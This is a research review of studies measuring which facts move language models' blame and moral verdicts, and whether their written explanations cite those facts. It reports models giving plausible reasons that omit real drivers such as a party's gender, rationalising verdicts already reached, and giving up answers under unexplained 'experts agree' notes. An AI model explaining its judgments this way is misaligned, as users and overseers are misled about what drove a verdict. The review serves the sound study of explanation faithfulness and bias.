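The formulas rest on the assumption that an explanation reports what influenced the verdict. A model asked why the nurse is to blame might instead be giving reasons why it is fair to blame her. Similarly, a judge's written opinion sets out the law that supports a ruling, and lawyers can assess it without knowing what persuaded the judge. On this view, "she had a duty to check" is a sound justification if she had the duty, even when the model's ratings barely depend on it. Siegel and colleagues accept that several justifications can be equally valid for one answer. This objection to the formulas is especially strong for blame, where people expect a justification.

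Treating an explanation as a justification weakens the case against a model that cites obligation too often. It also excuses some omissions, such as the victim's gender, which a justification should leave out because it doesn't justify any verdict. But readers still don't learn that the model would have rated the same nurse a point lower if the patient had been a man.

A justification also commits whoever gives it to treating similar cases alike. If the duty to check is what makes the nurse blameworthy, a nurse without that duty should get less blame unless some other ground applies. In one of the driverless car dilemmas described by Mayne and colleagues, staying on course killed four men and swerving killed four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the genders, it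 swerved into the men. The principle applies equally to both versions, so the explanation fails both as a justification and as a report of what drove the choice.

How much the objection matters depends on what the model was asked. Matton and colleagues told their models to "verbalize how you are thinking about the problem", which asks for a report, so it is hard to excuse the low scores by saying the models were offering justifications. "Why is the nurse to blame?" could be asking for either a report or a justification. An experimenter could ask a model that question and then, in separate conversations about the same vignettes, ask which facts had changed its rating. If the mention rate for obligation fell from 80% to 20%, the model had probably been justifying its verdict the first time. If the rate for gender stayed at zero, the model would have left out a real cause even when asked for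 causes.

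## Which facts move models' blame and responsibility ratings

Several grohave measured which facts change language models' verdicts, but nearly all asked the models only for a number or a choice, without an explanation. Their results therefore show which factors a faithful explanation would have to cite, but not whether the models' explanations cite them. Only some of these experiments asked about blame, while others asked about cause, permissibility, character or what to do.

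### Similar answers, different weights

Similar average ratings don't show that the same facts produced them, even when they are as close as the 4.43 (models) and 4.42 (people) out of 5 for responsibility in a healthcare vignette in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026). Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made this point early on, in *MoCa*. They collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers, 144 about whether someone or something caused an outcome and 62 about whether an act was morally permissible. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused it to break.

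Experts labelled the factors in each story, such as whether an event was unusual and whether a harm was a means or a side effect. Twenty-five people gave a yes or no answer to each story. Nie and colleagues then classed the answers as yes, no or ambiguous, and counted how often a model's class matched people's. GPT-4 matched most often, at 43% for questions about cause and 42% for questions about permissibility. Random guessing would match about 33% of the time.

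They also estimated the effect of each factor:

effect = average P(yes) in stories with the feature − average P(yes) in stories without it

People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event the cause when it was unusual than when it was normal. They were also more likely to pick an event that broke a rule, like Billy's climb, than one that was merely out of the ordinary. GPT-4 shared this tendency. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, had a strong tendency in the opposite direction. It still agreed with people on 41% of the causal stories, almost as often as GPT-4, so the overall score doesn't show this difference.

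In Nie and colleagues' study, people rated harm as a side effect more permissible than harm as a means, but no model clearly did. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 did, as people did. The two studies used different stories and methods. Nie and colleagues compared averages over stories from different papers, so other differences between the stories could affect their estimates. Their estimates are also rough because they had only 62 permissibility stories.

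Nie and colleagues also gave models a few examples and had them label the factors in the stories. One model labeled 85.5% of the causal factors and 70.9% of the moral ones correctly. A model can therefore identify a factor without giving it the weight that people do, and it could easily write a plausible explanation that cites factors that didn't drive its verdict. The researchers collected explanations for 80 answers that differed from people's, but used them to check whether the models had misread the stories. GPT-4 had not misread the story in any of its 20 answers, while a much smaller model had misread it in 11. The researchers did not compare the factors cited in the explanations with each factor's effect on the models' answers.

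A factor can also have a large effect on people and almost none on a model. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), models closely matched people's ratings of 30 moral scenarios until the experimenters changed a few words. People rated campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning to release wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally.

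### Blame when a team fails

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Actual or counterfactual?* (2025), tested how language models judge responsibility in a numerical task instead of moral stories. Two contestants on a fictional game show try to lift a box together. Each exerts a force equal to their strength, from 1 to 10, multiplied by their effort, from 0% to 100%. They succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box. Ten language models received all these numbers and the outcome, then rated each contestant's blame for a failure or credit for a success from 0 to 10.

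The researchers compared the ratings with seven cognitive models, which are formulas for how a person might assign responsibility. Three of the formulas use only the contestants' actual force, effort or strength. After a failure, the force formula assigns more blame to whoever exerted less force, the effort formula to whoever tried less, and the strength formula to whoever was stronger.

Three more formulas depend on P, the chance that a contestant would have saved the lift by trying harder while the partner's effort stayed the same. P equals the share of higher effort levels, counted in steps of 1%, that would have lifted the box. The first formula sets a contestant's blame equal to their own P. The second sets it to 1 minus the partner's P, so a contestant gets less blame if the partner could easily have saved the lift. The third averages the two. After a success, P is instead the chance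 that the lift would have failed if the contestant had tried less.

The seventh formula, the ensemble, averages the effort formula with the one that uses both contestants' P, so it combines how hard people tried with how much difference trying harder would have made.

In an example from Xiang and colleagues, contestants A and B both have a strength of 5, and the box weighs 5. A uses 20% effort and B uses 60%, so they exert forces of 1 and 3 and fail to lift the box. A would have needed at least 40% effort for the lift to succeed. Of the 80 effort levels from 21% to 100%, 61 are high enough, so A's P is 61/80, or 0.76. B would have needed at least 80%, and 21 of the 40 levels from 61% to 100% are high enough, so B's P is 0.53.

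Because A and B are equally strong, whoever tries less also exerts less force, so the case can't separate the force formula from the effort formula. In an invented second case that can, C has a strength of 10 and tries at 20%, while D has a strength of 4 and tries at 50%. Both exert a force of 2, and they fail to lift the same box. The table gives the blame from each formula, from 0 to 1.

| Formula | A | B | C | D |
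|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Strength | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Effort | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Own P | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| 1 minus partner's P | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Average of the two rows above | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Ensemble | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

The force formula assigns equal blame to C and D. The ensemble assigns much more blame to C than to D, because C was strong, barely tried and could easily have made the lift succeed.

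*Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues) compares ratings from three OpenAI models with those from an earlier experiment on people, using 55 scenarios in which two contestants had the same strength, effort or force. After a failure, people and the two larger models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, blamed the contestants as follows.

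| Contestants had the same | People | GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | More blame for trying less | More blame for trying less |
| Effort | About equal blame | More blame for the weaker one |
| Force | More blame for the stronger one, who tried less | About equal blame |

The middle row is the hardest to defend, because the models gave more blame to the weaker of two people who tried equally hard. Under the Path Model of Blame, a lack of capacity should instead reduce blame for an unintentional outcome.

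The correlations for all ten models show a similar pattern, with exceptions.

| Language model | Force, failure | Ensemble, failure | Force, success | Ensemble, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
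| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.78 | −0.49 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

For people, the ensemble's correlations were 0.92 after failures and 0.90 after successes. Both formulas fit the language models' ratings well after successes, so those ratings do little to show which formula describes the models better. The evidence that models mainly use force comes from their ratings after failures, which the force formula fits clearly better for seven of the ten models. Neither formula fits Qwen2.5 72B particularly well. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 7B gave more blame to contestants who had exerted more force, as if they were rating credit instead of blame.

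Larger models in the same family generally came closer to people's ratings after failures. The correlation between the model's and people's blame ratings was −0.11 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for GPT-4, compared with 0.79 to 0.90 for credit ratings. All ten models are now old, so newer ones may have closed the gap.

The difference also appears in successes. When two contestants made the same effort and succeeded, the OpenAI models gave more credit to the stronger one, while people gave about equal credit. When asked to set a bonus payment instead of rating blame or credit, people gave bonuses that followed effort almost perfectly, while the models' bonuses followed force.

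It is unclear why the models relied on force. Xiang and colleagues suggest that internet text may emphasize results over effort, or that the models may be poor at working out what could have happened. The models had to give a number without writing any reasoning first, which may have contributed to the second problem because P takes some arithmetic. But that difficulty can't be the whole reason, because the prompt stated each contestant's effort as a percentage and the models still gave it less weight than people did.

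Xiang and colleagues use "blame" to mean responsibility for a failure, which is broader than moral criticism, so contestants in their game show can be blamed without having wronged anyone. Their design would make a good test of explanations. If GPT-4 gave more blame to the weaker of two equally hard-working contestants and explained that this person "didn't try hard enough", the explanation would be both false and unfaithful. They collected only numbers, so they couldn't check for this.

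### Similar judgments of a whistleblower, different motives

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, looked at the motives that models attribute to people. In their story, a physician named Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent, tells the hospital's compliance department, tells the authorities or tells a national newspaper. Each respondent read one version and rated Dr Bauer from 1 to 6 on 16 character traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and on four kinds of motive:

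- duty, such as wanting to do the right thing
- helping others
- self-interest, such as wanting to gain an advantage
- hostility, such as wanting to humiliate others.

The human ratings came from two published samples, of 125 and 742 people. Five language models each gave 200 responses to every version, in two sets that matched the samples in wording and demographics. The next table shows how the average ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud in any way instead of staying silent. It uses the smaller human sample, whose members read about the events as if they had recently happened in their own team.

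| Rating of Dr Bauer | Change in people | Changes in the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both thought better of Dr Bauer for speaking up, and both attributed the decision to duty. Every model also saw a greater wish to help others, which people did not. In this sample, the models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated with people's at 0.90 or higher, but correlations over four averages can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the silent Dr Bauer and the one who went to the newspaper almost the same, at 4.09 and 4.08.

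The average for hostility also hides some variation. People's ratings of hostility barely differed between silence (2.06) and an internal report (1.98), but jumped to 3.68 when Dr Bauer went to the newspaper. Two of the five models' ratings reflected some of this suspicion of someone who goes to the press. Ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B rose by about 1.1 points, while the other three models' ratings hardly changed.

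Wu and Dreher then tested how each motive related to the character ratings, controlling for the version of the story and the other motives. People who saw more hostility in Dr Bauer rated the doctor's character lower, with coefficients between −0.13 and −0.15. The link was weaker in most models, with coefficients between −0.07 and +0.01. The difference from people was statistically significant for four of the five models and narrowly missed significance for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Duty was also less closely related to character in three models than in people, while self-interest was related to character similarly in models and people.

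Wu and Dreher warn against reading these coefficients as the weights behind the character judgment. The models gave the motive and character ratings in the same response, so either could have influenced the other, or both could reflect a general impression of Dr Bauer. Many of the ratings were also at the top of the scale, which can distort the coefficients. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave the maximum for duty every time Dr Bauer reported internally or to the authorities. To measure the effect of hostility, an experimenter would have to state the motive in the story and vary it.

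The models also answered as invented members of the German public, each with a given age and gender, so their ratings may differ from those they would give without a persona. Wu and Dreher told them not to add any explanation, but the motive ratings suggest that a model asked why Dr Bauer deserves praise would probably mention a wish to help patients or colleagues. People reading the same story didn't see that wish as any stronger in a whistleblower than in a silent bystander.

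### Changing the context of a dilemma

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed facts within a story, which gives better evidence of an effect than comparing ratings from the same response. They started with 302 dilemmas in which a person must decide whether to break a moral rule, such as "do not kill". In one, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They then wrote up to three variations of each dilemma:

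- The consequentialist variation spells out the benefits of breaking the rule. Killing the leader could also prevent further crimes by the gang.
- The emotional variation describes suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. The hostages' terrified screams are audible on a recording.
- The relational variation makes the people at risk close to the decision maker. The hostages are "your family".

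Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the newest, and measured how much each variation changed the probability that a model would choose to break the rule. They asked each question 60 times, using three wordings and both orders of the two actions. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Nearly all became more likely to break it in all three variations, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that strongly favoured the rule in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

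They also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, who saw one version of each.

| Variation | Average shift in people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.083 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Emotional | 0.105 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| Relational | 0.122 | 0.05 to 0.19 |

Most models shifted furthest in the consequentialist variation, where people shifted least. However, the order of the variations for people is uncertain because the intervals overlap heavily. The survey also told people to go with their gut feeling, which may have reduced the effect of spelled-out benefits. Most participants were European and under 35.

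The comparison for individual dilemmas is more convincing. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, more than any other model, while OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed on only 35%. But the dilemmas where the emotional variation affected people most tended to be those where it affected OpenHermes 2.5 most, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini and only 0.11 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's correlations for the other two variations were close to zero. As in the causal stories, a model's agreement with people on the original question poorly predicted which facts would change its answer.

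In a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, adding details about sleepless nights and anxiety took some GPT and Claude models from never choosing the rule-breaking action to always choosing it. In another dilemma, where a soldier had orders to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three variations changed people's responses a lot but hardly affected the models'.

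Sauter and Schirmer ran their main experiment with the models' reasoning features off, then repeated it with reasoning on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 8B's consequentialist shift changed the most, falling from 0.175 to 0.116. The other shifts changed by no more than about 0.015.

They could also control the shifts by changing a model's internal state. In Llama 3.1 8B, they subtracted the internal state for each original dilemma from the one for its variation and averaged the differences. Adding this average to the model's internal state made its choices more sensitive to the context, and subtracting it made them less so.

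The models were choosing what to do, not judging someone who had done it, so these results don't measure blame. A context that makes breaking a rule more acceptable should also reduce blame for breaking it, but Sauter and Schirmer didn't test that. They also had no control in which they added a morally irrelevant detail, so some of the shift in the consequentialist and emotional variations could come from adding any text. This is less of a concern for the relational variation, which mostly replaces a few words.

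### Facts about the defendant, the judge and the narrator

Legal cases are closer to blame, and *Judge AI* (Posner, 2026) describes an experiment that varied how sympathetic a defendant was and how strong the relevant precedent was. GPT-4o behaved more like law students, who stuck closely to the law, than like judges, who were more willing to set it aside when they thought it led to a bad result. The experiment measured legal decisions, though, and a judge can rule against someone without blaming them.

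*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) measured blame itself by asking models how much they agreed with statements about blame and punishment in legal vignettes. Anger unrelated to a case makes people judge it more harshly. When the experimenters induced such anger in models, some became harsher too, but in others the effect was weak, absent or reversed, depending on the method and settings. Models' explanations are likely to omit influences such as this anger and the victim's gender.

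*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used forum conflicts to test how people's descriptions of their own conduct affect models' verdicts. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view changed whom the models blamed. Verdicts also moved towards blaming the narrator when the experimenters added self-criticism to the narrator's account, and adding self-justification could have the same effect.

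This effect is hard to classify because the experiment changed both what the narrator admitted and how guilty the narrator sounded. If the narrator admits to behaving this way often, that is new evidence and a good reason for more blame. If the narrator only sounds guiltier about the same act, the model is penalising candour. A cleaner experiment would hold the admitted facts fixed and vary only the tone. If the verdict still changed, a faithful explanation would have to cite the narrator's tone as well as what the narrator did.

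## Factors that change the verdict while the explanation gives other reasons

A model's explanations can show which reasons go with which verdicts, but not which facts produced the verdicts. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) collected explanations from seven models for 10,826 posts on the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole?, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The models, all now old, each chose one of five verdicts and wrote a paragraph of reasons. The possible verdicts were that the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information.

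The researchers trained classifiers to detect six moral themes in these paragraphs, such as fairness, harm and feelings. They then compared how often a model gave each verdict with and without each theme in its explanation. GPT-4 put all the blame on the other party 15% more often when its explanation invoked fairness. Claude Haiku did so nearly 30% less often when its explanation mentioned feelings.

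Sachdeva and van Nuenen's comparison can't establish their claim that fairness had a significant impact on verdicts. A story about unfair treatment could lead a model both to clear the narrator and to write about fairness. Or the model might first decide to clear the narrator, then write about fairness because that is a natural way to defend someone. When the researchers looked for the themes in the posts themselves, the links with verdicts were broadly similar but smaller, and some were not significant. This fits the idea that part of the association arises when the model writes its defence, although classifier errors could also contribute.

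One post shows how little we can learn about a verdict from the theme a model cites. The narrator's sister, who has social anxiety, asked the narrator to buy her emergency contraception, and the narrator told her to buy it herself. The seven models gave four different verdicts, though most of them cited the same tension between supporting an anxious sister and encouraging her to face her fears. The top comment on Reddit blamed the narrator because the sister urgently needed the pill. The models' explanations hardly discussed that urgency, but it could still have affected some of their verdicts. To test this, an experimenter would have to change the request to something less urgent, such as cough medicine, and see whether the verdicts changed.

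### The gender of the two people in a conflict

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of gender in this way in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*. They chose 11,270 posts from the same forum, each about a conflict between the narrator and one other person. At least 70% of the votes on each post had gone to one verdict, so these were fairly clear cases. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each post into four versions, one for each combination of male or female narrator and male or female other party. Four models then said whether the narrator was at fault and gave a one-sentence reason.

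| Model | Verdicts that changed with gender | Changes that favoured women | Odds of blame if the narrator is a woman | Odds of blame if the other party is a woman | Net rise in blame if the other party is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.3% | 64% | × 0.74 | × 3.46 | 2.6 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | × 0.65 | × 9.19 | 8.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | × 0.48 | × 8.08 | 3.8 points |
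| Qwen3 32B | 19.1% | 64% | × 0.91 | × 2.72 | 9.4 points |

All four models favoured women, blaming the narrator less often when the narrator was a woman and more often when the other party was a woman. Making the narrator a woman reduced blame by only 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points. The other party's gender had a larger effect, even though the models were judging only the narrator.

The odds ratios look much larger than the changes in percentage points because they describe the effect on a single post. Multiplying the odds by 9.19 turns a 30% chance of blame into about 80%, but a 1% chance into about 8%. Most posts were far from the point where the verdict could change. Qwen3 32B has the smallest odds ratio for the other party's gender but the largest net rise, because more of its verdicts were near that point. The net rise is a better measure of how many users would get a different answer.

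Some of the changes were random. In the main experiment, each model gave one verdict per version. When Sharma and colleagues asked five times about each version of 150 posts, GPT-5 mini's answers matched its most common verdict for that version 90% to 93% of the time. With two possible verdicts, two answers to an identical text would therefore disagree roughly 11% to 20% of the time, at least as often as answers to versions with different genders did (10.7%). But random changes should go equally in both directions, and 3,502 of GPT-5 mini's changes favoured women while 1,326 went the other way. This imbalance, rather than the overall rate of change, is the evidence for a gender effect.

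The type of couple is another possible cause, because changing one partner's gender in a post about a romantic relationship also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, or the reverse. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were explicitly not about romance. A female other party still raised the odds of blame in every model, by a factor of about 2.1 to 4.2. A female narrator still lowered the odds significantly in three models, while the result for Qwen3 32B narrowly missed significance. These effects are smaller than the overall ones, which suggests that romantic conflicts account for much of the overall effect, but they can't account for all of it.

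The main results also count against the couple explanation. Changing the partner to a woman creates a different-sex couple when the narrator is a man and a same-sex couple when the narrator is a woman. If the type of couple drove the verdicts, the edit should have opposite effects in the two cases, but it increased blame in both.

In a check of 50 rewritten posts, the text expressed the intended gender for 92% of narrators and all other parties. GPT-4o was instructed to move a pregnancy to another character when a gender swap would have made a man pregnant, and who is pregnant can matter morally. Such cases are probably too rare to explain a pattern across thousands of posts.

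### A refusal to move

In one conflict, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts the degree would be worth the extra rent and student debt. The partner enrols anyway and then quits. The table gives the models' verdicts and reasons in paraphrase.

| Model | The partner is a man | The partner is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Not at fault: it is reasonable to turn down an expensive move | At fault: he made moving depend on whether her degree would pay |
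| Llama 3.1 70B | Not at fault: he made a sensible financial decision | At fault: he put money ahead of her educational goals |
| Qwen3 32B | Not at fault: he had told his partner his concerns and conditions | At fault: he was inconsiderate not to support her studies |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Not at fault: his financial concerns were valid | Not at fault: his decision rested on financial concerns |

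Llama 3.1 70B's explanations cited the narrator's financial concerns both times, first to excuse him and then to blame him. Counting how often the explanations mentioned money would therefore show no difference between the two. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so a user who saw only one version would have no reason to be suspicious.

None of the eight explanations gives gender as a reason. They contain words such as "girlfriend" only because the story does. GPT-5 mini also criticised the girlfriend for enrolling and quitting. It found both people at fault, but its verdict counts as one against the narrator because the instructions told the models to use the same label whether the narrator alone or both people were at fault.

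One example can't show that gender caused these changes, because each verdict could have differed on another run and the researchers picked this post as an illustration. The change in wording is also weak evidence. In a different task, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that models acting as judges largely rewrote their explanations between test conditions even when their decisions stayed the same. A fair comparison would sample many explanations of each version and check whether the reasons differ more between versions than within one.

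Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of gender on blame, but they only gave examples of explanations that omitted gender and didn't count how often explanations cited it. That rate could well be close to zero, but the explanations were limited to one sentence, which leaves no room for most of what affected a verdict. Three of the four models also reasoned before answering, and gender might have come up in that reasoning. A proper count would include this reasoning and longer explanations.

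*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested for unstated biases in models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Its automated method proposes possible biases, tests whether each one changes a model's decisions, and checks whether the model's chain of thought cites it as a justification. Across seven models, it found effects that the models did not cite as justifications, including those of gender, race, religion and, less obviously, the formality of an applicant's writing. Together with the unmentioned effect of wealth that Matton and colleagues found, these results make it likely that explanations of blame also omit gender.

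### Whether gender changes how models interpret the facts

Perhaps the explanations are accurate but incomplete. A model might interpret the same refusal as more hurtful when the partner is a woman, and then blame the narrator for the hurt. The explanation "He was inconsiderate" would then give the immediate reason for the verdict but omit that the partner's gender affected how inconsiderate he seemed.

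Sharma and colleagues had the models rate the other party in 15% of the posts from 1 to 10 on seven qualities. On average across posts, all four models rated women as more harmed (by 0.29 to 0.47 points), more deserving of sympathy (0.42 to 0.50), more reasonable (0.29 to 0.49) and less responsible for the conflict than men in the same position.

The ratings often changed more when the verdict changed. In some cases with a male narrator, GPT-5 mini cleared him when the other party was a man but blamed him when the other party was a woman. In those cases, it rated the woman's reasonableness 0.82 points higher than that of a man in the same role. When it cleared the narrator both times, the difference was 0.41 points. Ratings of harm and sympathy followed the same pattern. The link between changes in verdict and ratings was also clear in Qwen3 32B and mostly present in Llama 3.1 70B, but almost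 absent in the DeepSeek model.

This reasonably supports the idea that gender affects interpretation, though the researchers caution that it doesn't show the ratings caused the verdicts. The models gave the ratings in response to a separate question. A general tendency to favour women could raise their ratings and change the verdict without either affecting the other. An experimenter could test this by stating in every version how upset the partner was and what harm they suffered. If the gender effect shrank, differences in assumed harm were part of the cause.

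Assumed harm could also affect what models infer about intention. According to *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026), people treat suffering as evidence that someone meant to cause it. If models do the same, assuming that a woman is more distressed would make the narrator's actions look more deliberate, and an explanation might then cite his selfish motive. This is speculative, because none of the seven ratings concerned the narrator's intention.

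Gender can occasionally be evidence about harm. A man who blocks a doorway during an argument may frighten a woman more than another man, and it would be fair to count that against him. The explanation should then give that reason so that readers can assess it. A partner's gender seems much less relevant to whether a degree justifies the rent. Even if the model rated the refusal as more hurtful to a woman, its explanation still omits gender, which changed the verdict.

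### What narrators say about themselves

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested the effects of narrators' self-criticism and self-justification on four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B), using 2,939 newer posts from the same forum. The experimenters added a sentence to each post, sometimes replacing one that contradicted it, without changing the events described. Some of the added sentences give a model a legitimate reason to change its verdict.

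| Added sentence | Verdicts that changed | Is it evidence about blame? |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator has reacted this way before | 12.1% | Yes, it reveals a pattern in the narrator's conduct |
| The other person has done this before | 10.6% | Yes, it reveals a pattern in the other person's conduct |
| Friends say the narrator was wrong | 11.6% | Weakly, since friends may know details that the post omits |
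| Friends say the narrator was right | 9.1% | Weakly, for the same reason |
| The narrator feels guilty | 10.5% | Weakly, since guilt may reflect something the post omits |
| The narrator denies doing anything wrong | 11.0% | Hardly, since it adds nothing about what happened |

These rates are not far above the 8.3% of verdicts that changed when the models judged the same post again, so the direction of the changes matters more here too. Friends' criticism had the largest effect, increasing blame for the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. A narrator's denial of wrongdoing also increased blame, by 1.9 points. Together, the three sentences meant to help the narrator changed 1,404 verdicts from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 938 from blaming to clearing.

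In the Path Model, a remark made afterwards doesn't change any of the facts that blame depends on. Some people would still blame the narrator more for a denial, because it might suggest a lack of remorse.

In one post, a man's girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asks him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. He asks whether she is sure, and she feels judged. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. The experimenters then replaced his closing question, which asked whether he was wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models now blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic", and Qwen2.5 72B called him "judgmental and unsupportive".

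The quoted explanations give his treatment of his girlfriend as the reason he is at fault, but that treatment was the same in both versions. If it was enough to put him at fault, it should have been enough in the first version too. The edit also removed a sign of doubt as well as adding a denial. Testing a version with neither sentence would show which change mattered.

The experimenters counted words that express confidence, such as "clearly", and words that express doubt, such as "perhaps", but not which facts the explanations cited. Explanations became slightly more hesitant when narrators criticised themselves and more confident when the experimenters retold the post in the third person. The larger change, in the third-person versions, was only a net gain of about one confident word in every 1,200. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* concludes that explanations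 are rationalisations shaped by the verdict. The word counts don't establish this, although the tea example fits it.

Retelling a post without the forum's first-person style changed far more verdicts than the added sentences did. Third-person retellings changed 27.3% of verdicts, and more neutral first-person retellings changed 21.3%. Some of these changes may be reasonable even though the events stay the same, because there is good reason to distrust people's accounts of their own quarrels, and a neutral third-person report removes that reason. The experimenters also renamed the verdicts to suit each retelling, so some of the effect may come from the new names.

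### The same post in a different format

Changing the format of the question adds no evidence about blame, because the post stays the same. In the original format, the model gave a verdict and then an explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, changed 22.5%.

When the experimenters gave the models the post without instructions, 55% of the verdicts differed. The share that put the narrator alone at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and the models often offered sympathy and practical advice instead. The 55% is approximate because another model had to infer the verdicts from these free-form replies. That model agreed only moderately with human readers on the exact category, although it did much better on whether the reply blamed the narrator at all.

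*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* calls format the largest source of instability, but it overstates the difference between format changes and added sentences. The format tests used equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, which gave extra weight to the least stable verdicts, those where GPT-4.1 had found everyone or no one at fault. The tests of added sentences used the full set of posts, where verdicts against the other party alone are much more common and more stable. Even so, a change in about one verdict in five is too large to dismiss as chance.

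Format can also affect how a model expresses a judgment without affecting the judgment itself. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that when negating a question changed a model's verdict in other tasks, the judgment researchers could read from its internal state mostly stayed the same. A stable verdict isn't necessarily a good one. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) separately tests whether verdicts stay the same when the order of options is reversed and whether models side with the narrator, because a model that always sided with the narrator would be perfectly consistent.

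If careful reasoning kept verdicts based on the facts, models that reason before answering should change their verdicts less when the format changes. The experimenters compared reasoning models with standard models from the same companies. The table shows how often each model gave the same verdict under all three structured formats.

| Company | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 67.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 69.2% (the same model with extended thinking) |
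| DeepSeek | 58.6% (V3) | 61.3% (R1) |
| Alibaba | 59.6% (Qwen2.5 72B) | 64.0% (QwQ-32B) |
| OpenAI | 58.9% (GPT-4.1) | 78.4% (o3-mini) |

The Anthropic comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it tests one model with thinking on and off, and consistency rises by only 1.4 percentage points. R1, a version of V3 with further training in reasoning, also shows only a small gain. The OpenAI models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be why o3-mini was more consistent.

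These gains may be small because the written reasoning often takes a side early. A model used as a coder classified 58% of the reasoning texts as having taken a side in the first third of their analysis, before weighing both parties' positions. Its labels matched those of human coders on 87% of a sample. Taking a side early is sensible in an easy case, but much of the later text could then be a defence of a verdict that the model had already reached.

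### Notes saying that experts agree

A user can also try to influence a verdict directly. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models 2,000 moral questions with two possible answers each. The questions asked for general moral judgments, such as whether an action is acceptable, and not for blame. Before some questions, they added a note saying that leading experts, or nearly all respondents, had chosen a particular option. The notes gave no reasons.

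On moral questions, the strongest notes led models to abandon 37.1% of their correct answers when the note favoured the wrong option, and to correct 36.8% of their wrong answers when it favoured the right one. On factual questions, the figures were 31.8% and 40.2%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly distinguish good pressure from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones.

The moral rates may be equal for a simpler reason. Without a note, the models answered only 50.3% of the moral questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. In both conditions, the note names the option that the model didn't choose. Whether a note counts as helpful or misleading depends on the official answer, so if the model's answers are unrelated to the official ones, the two rates should be about equal.

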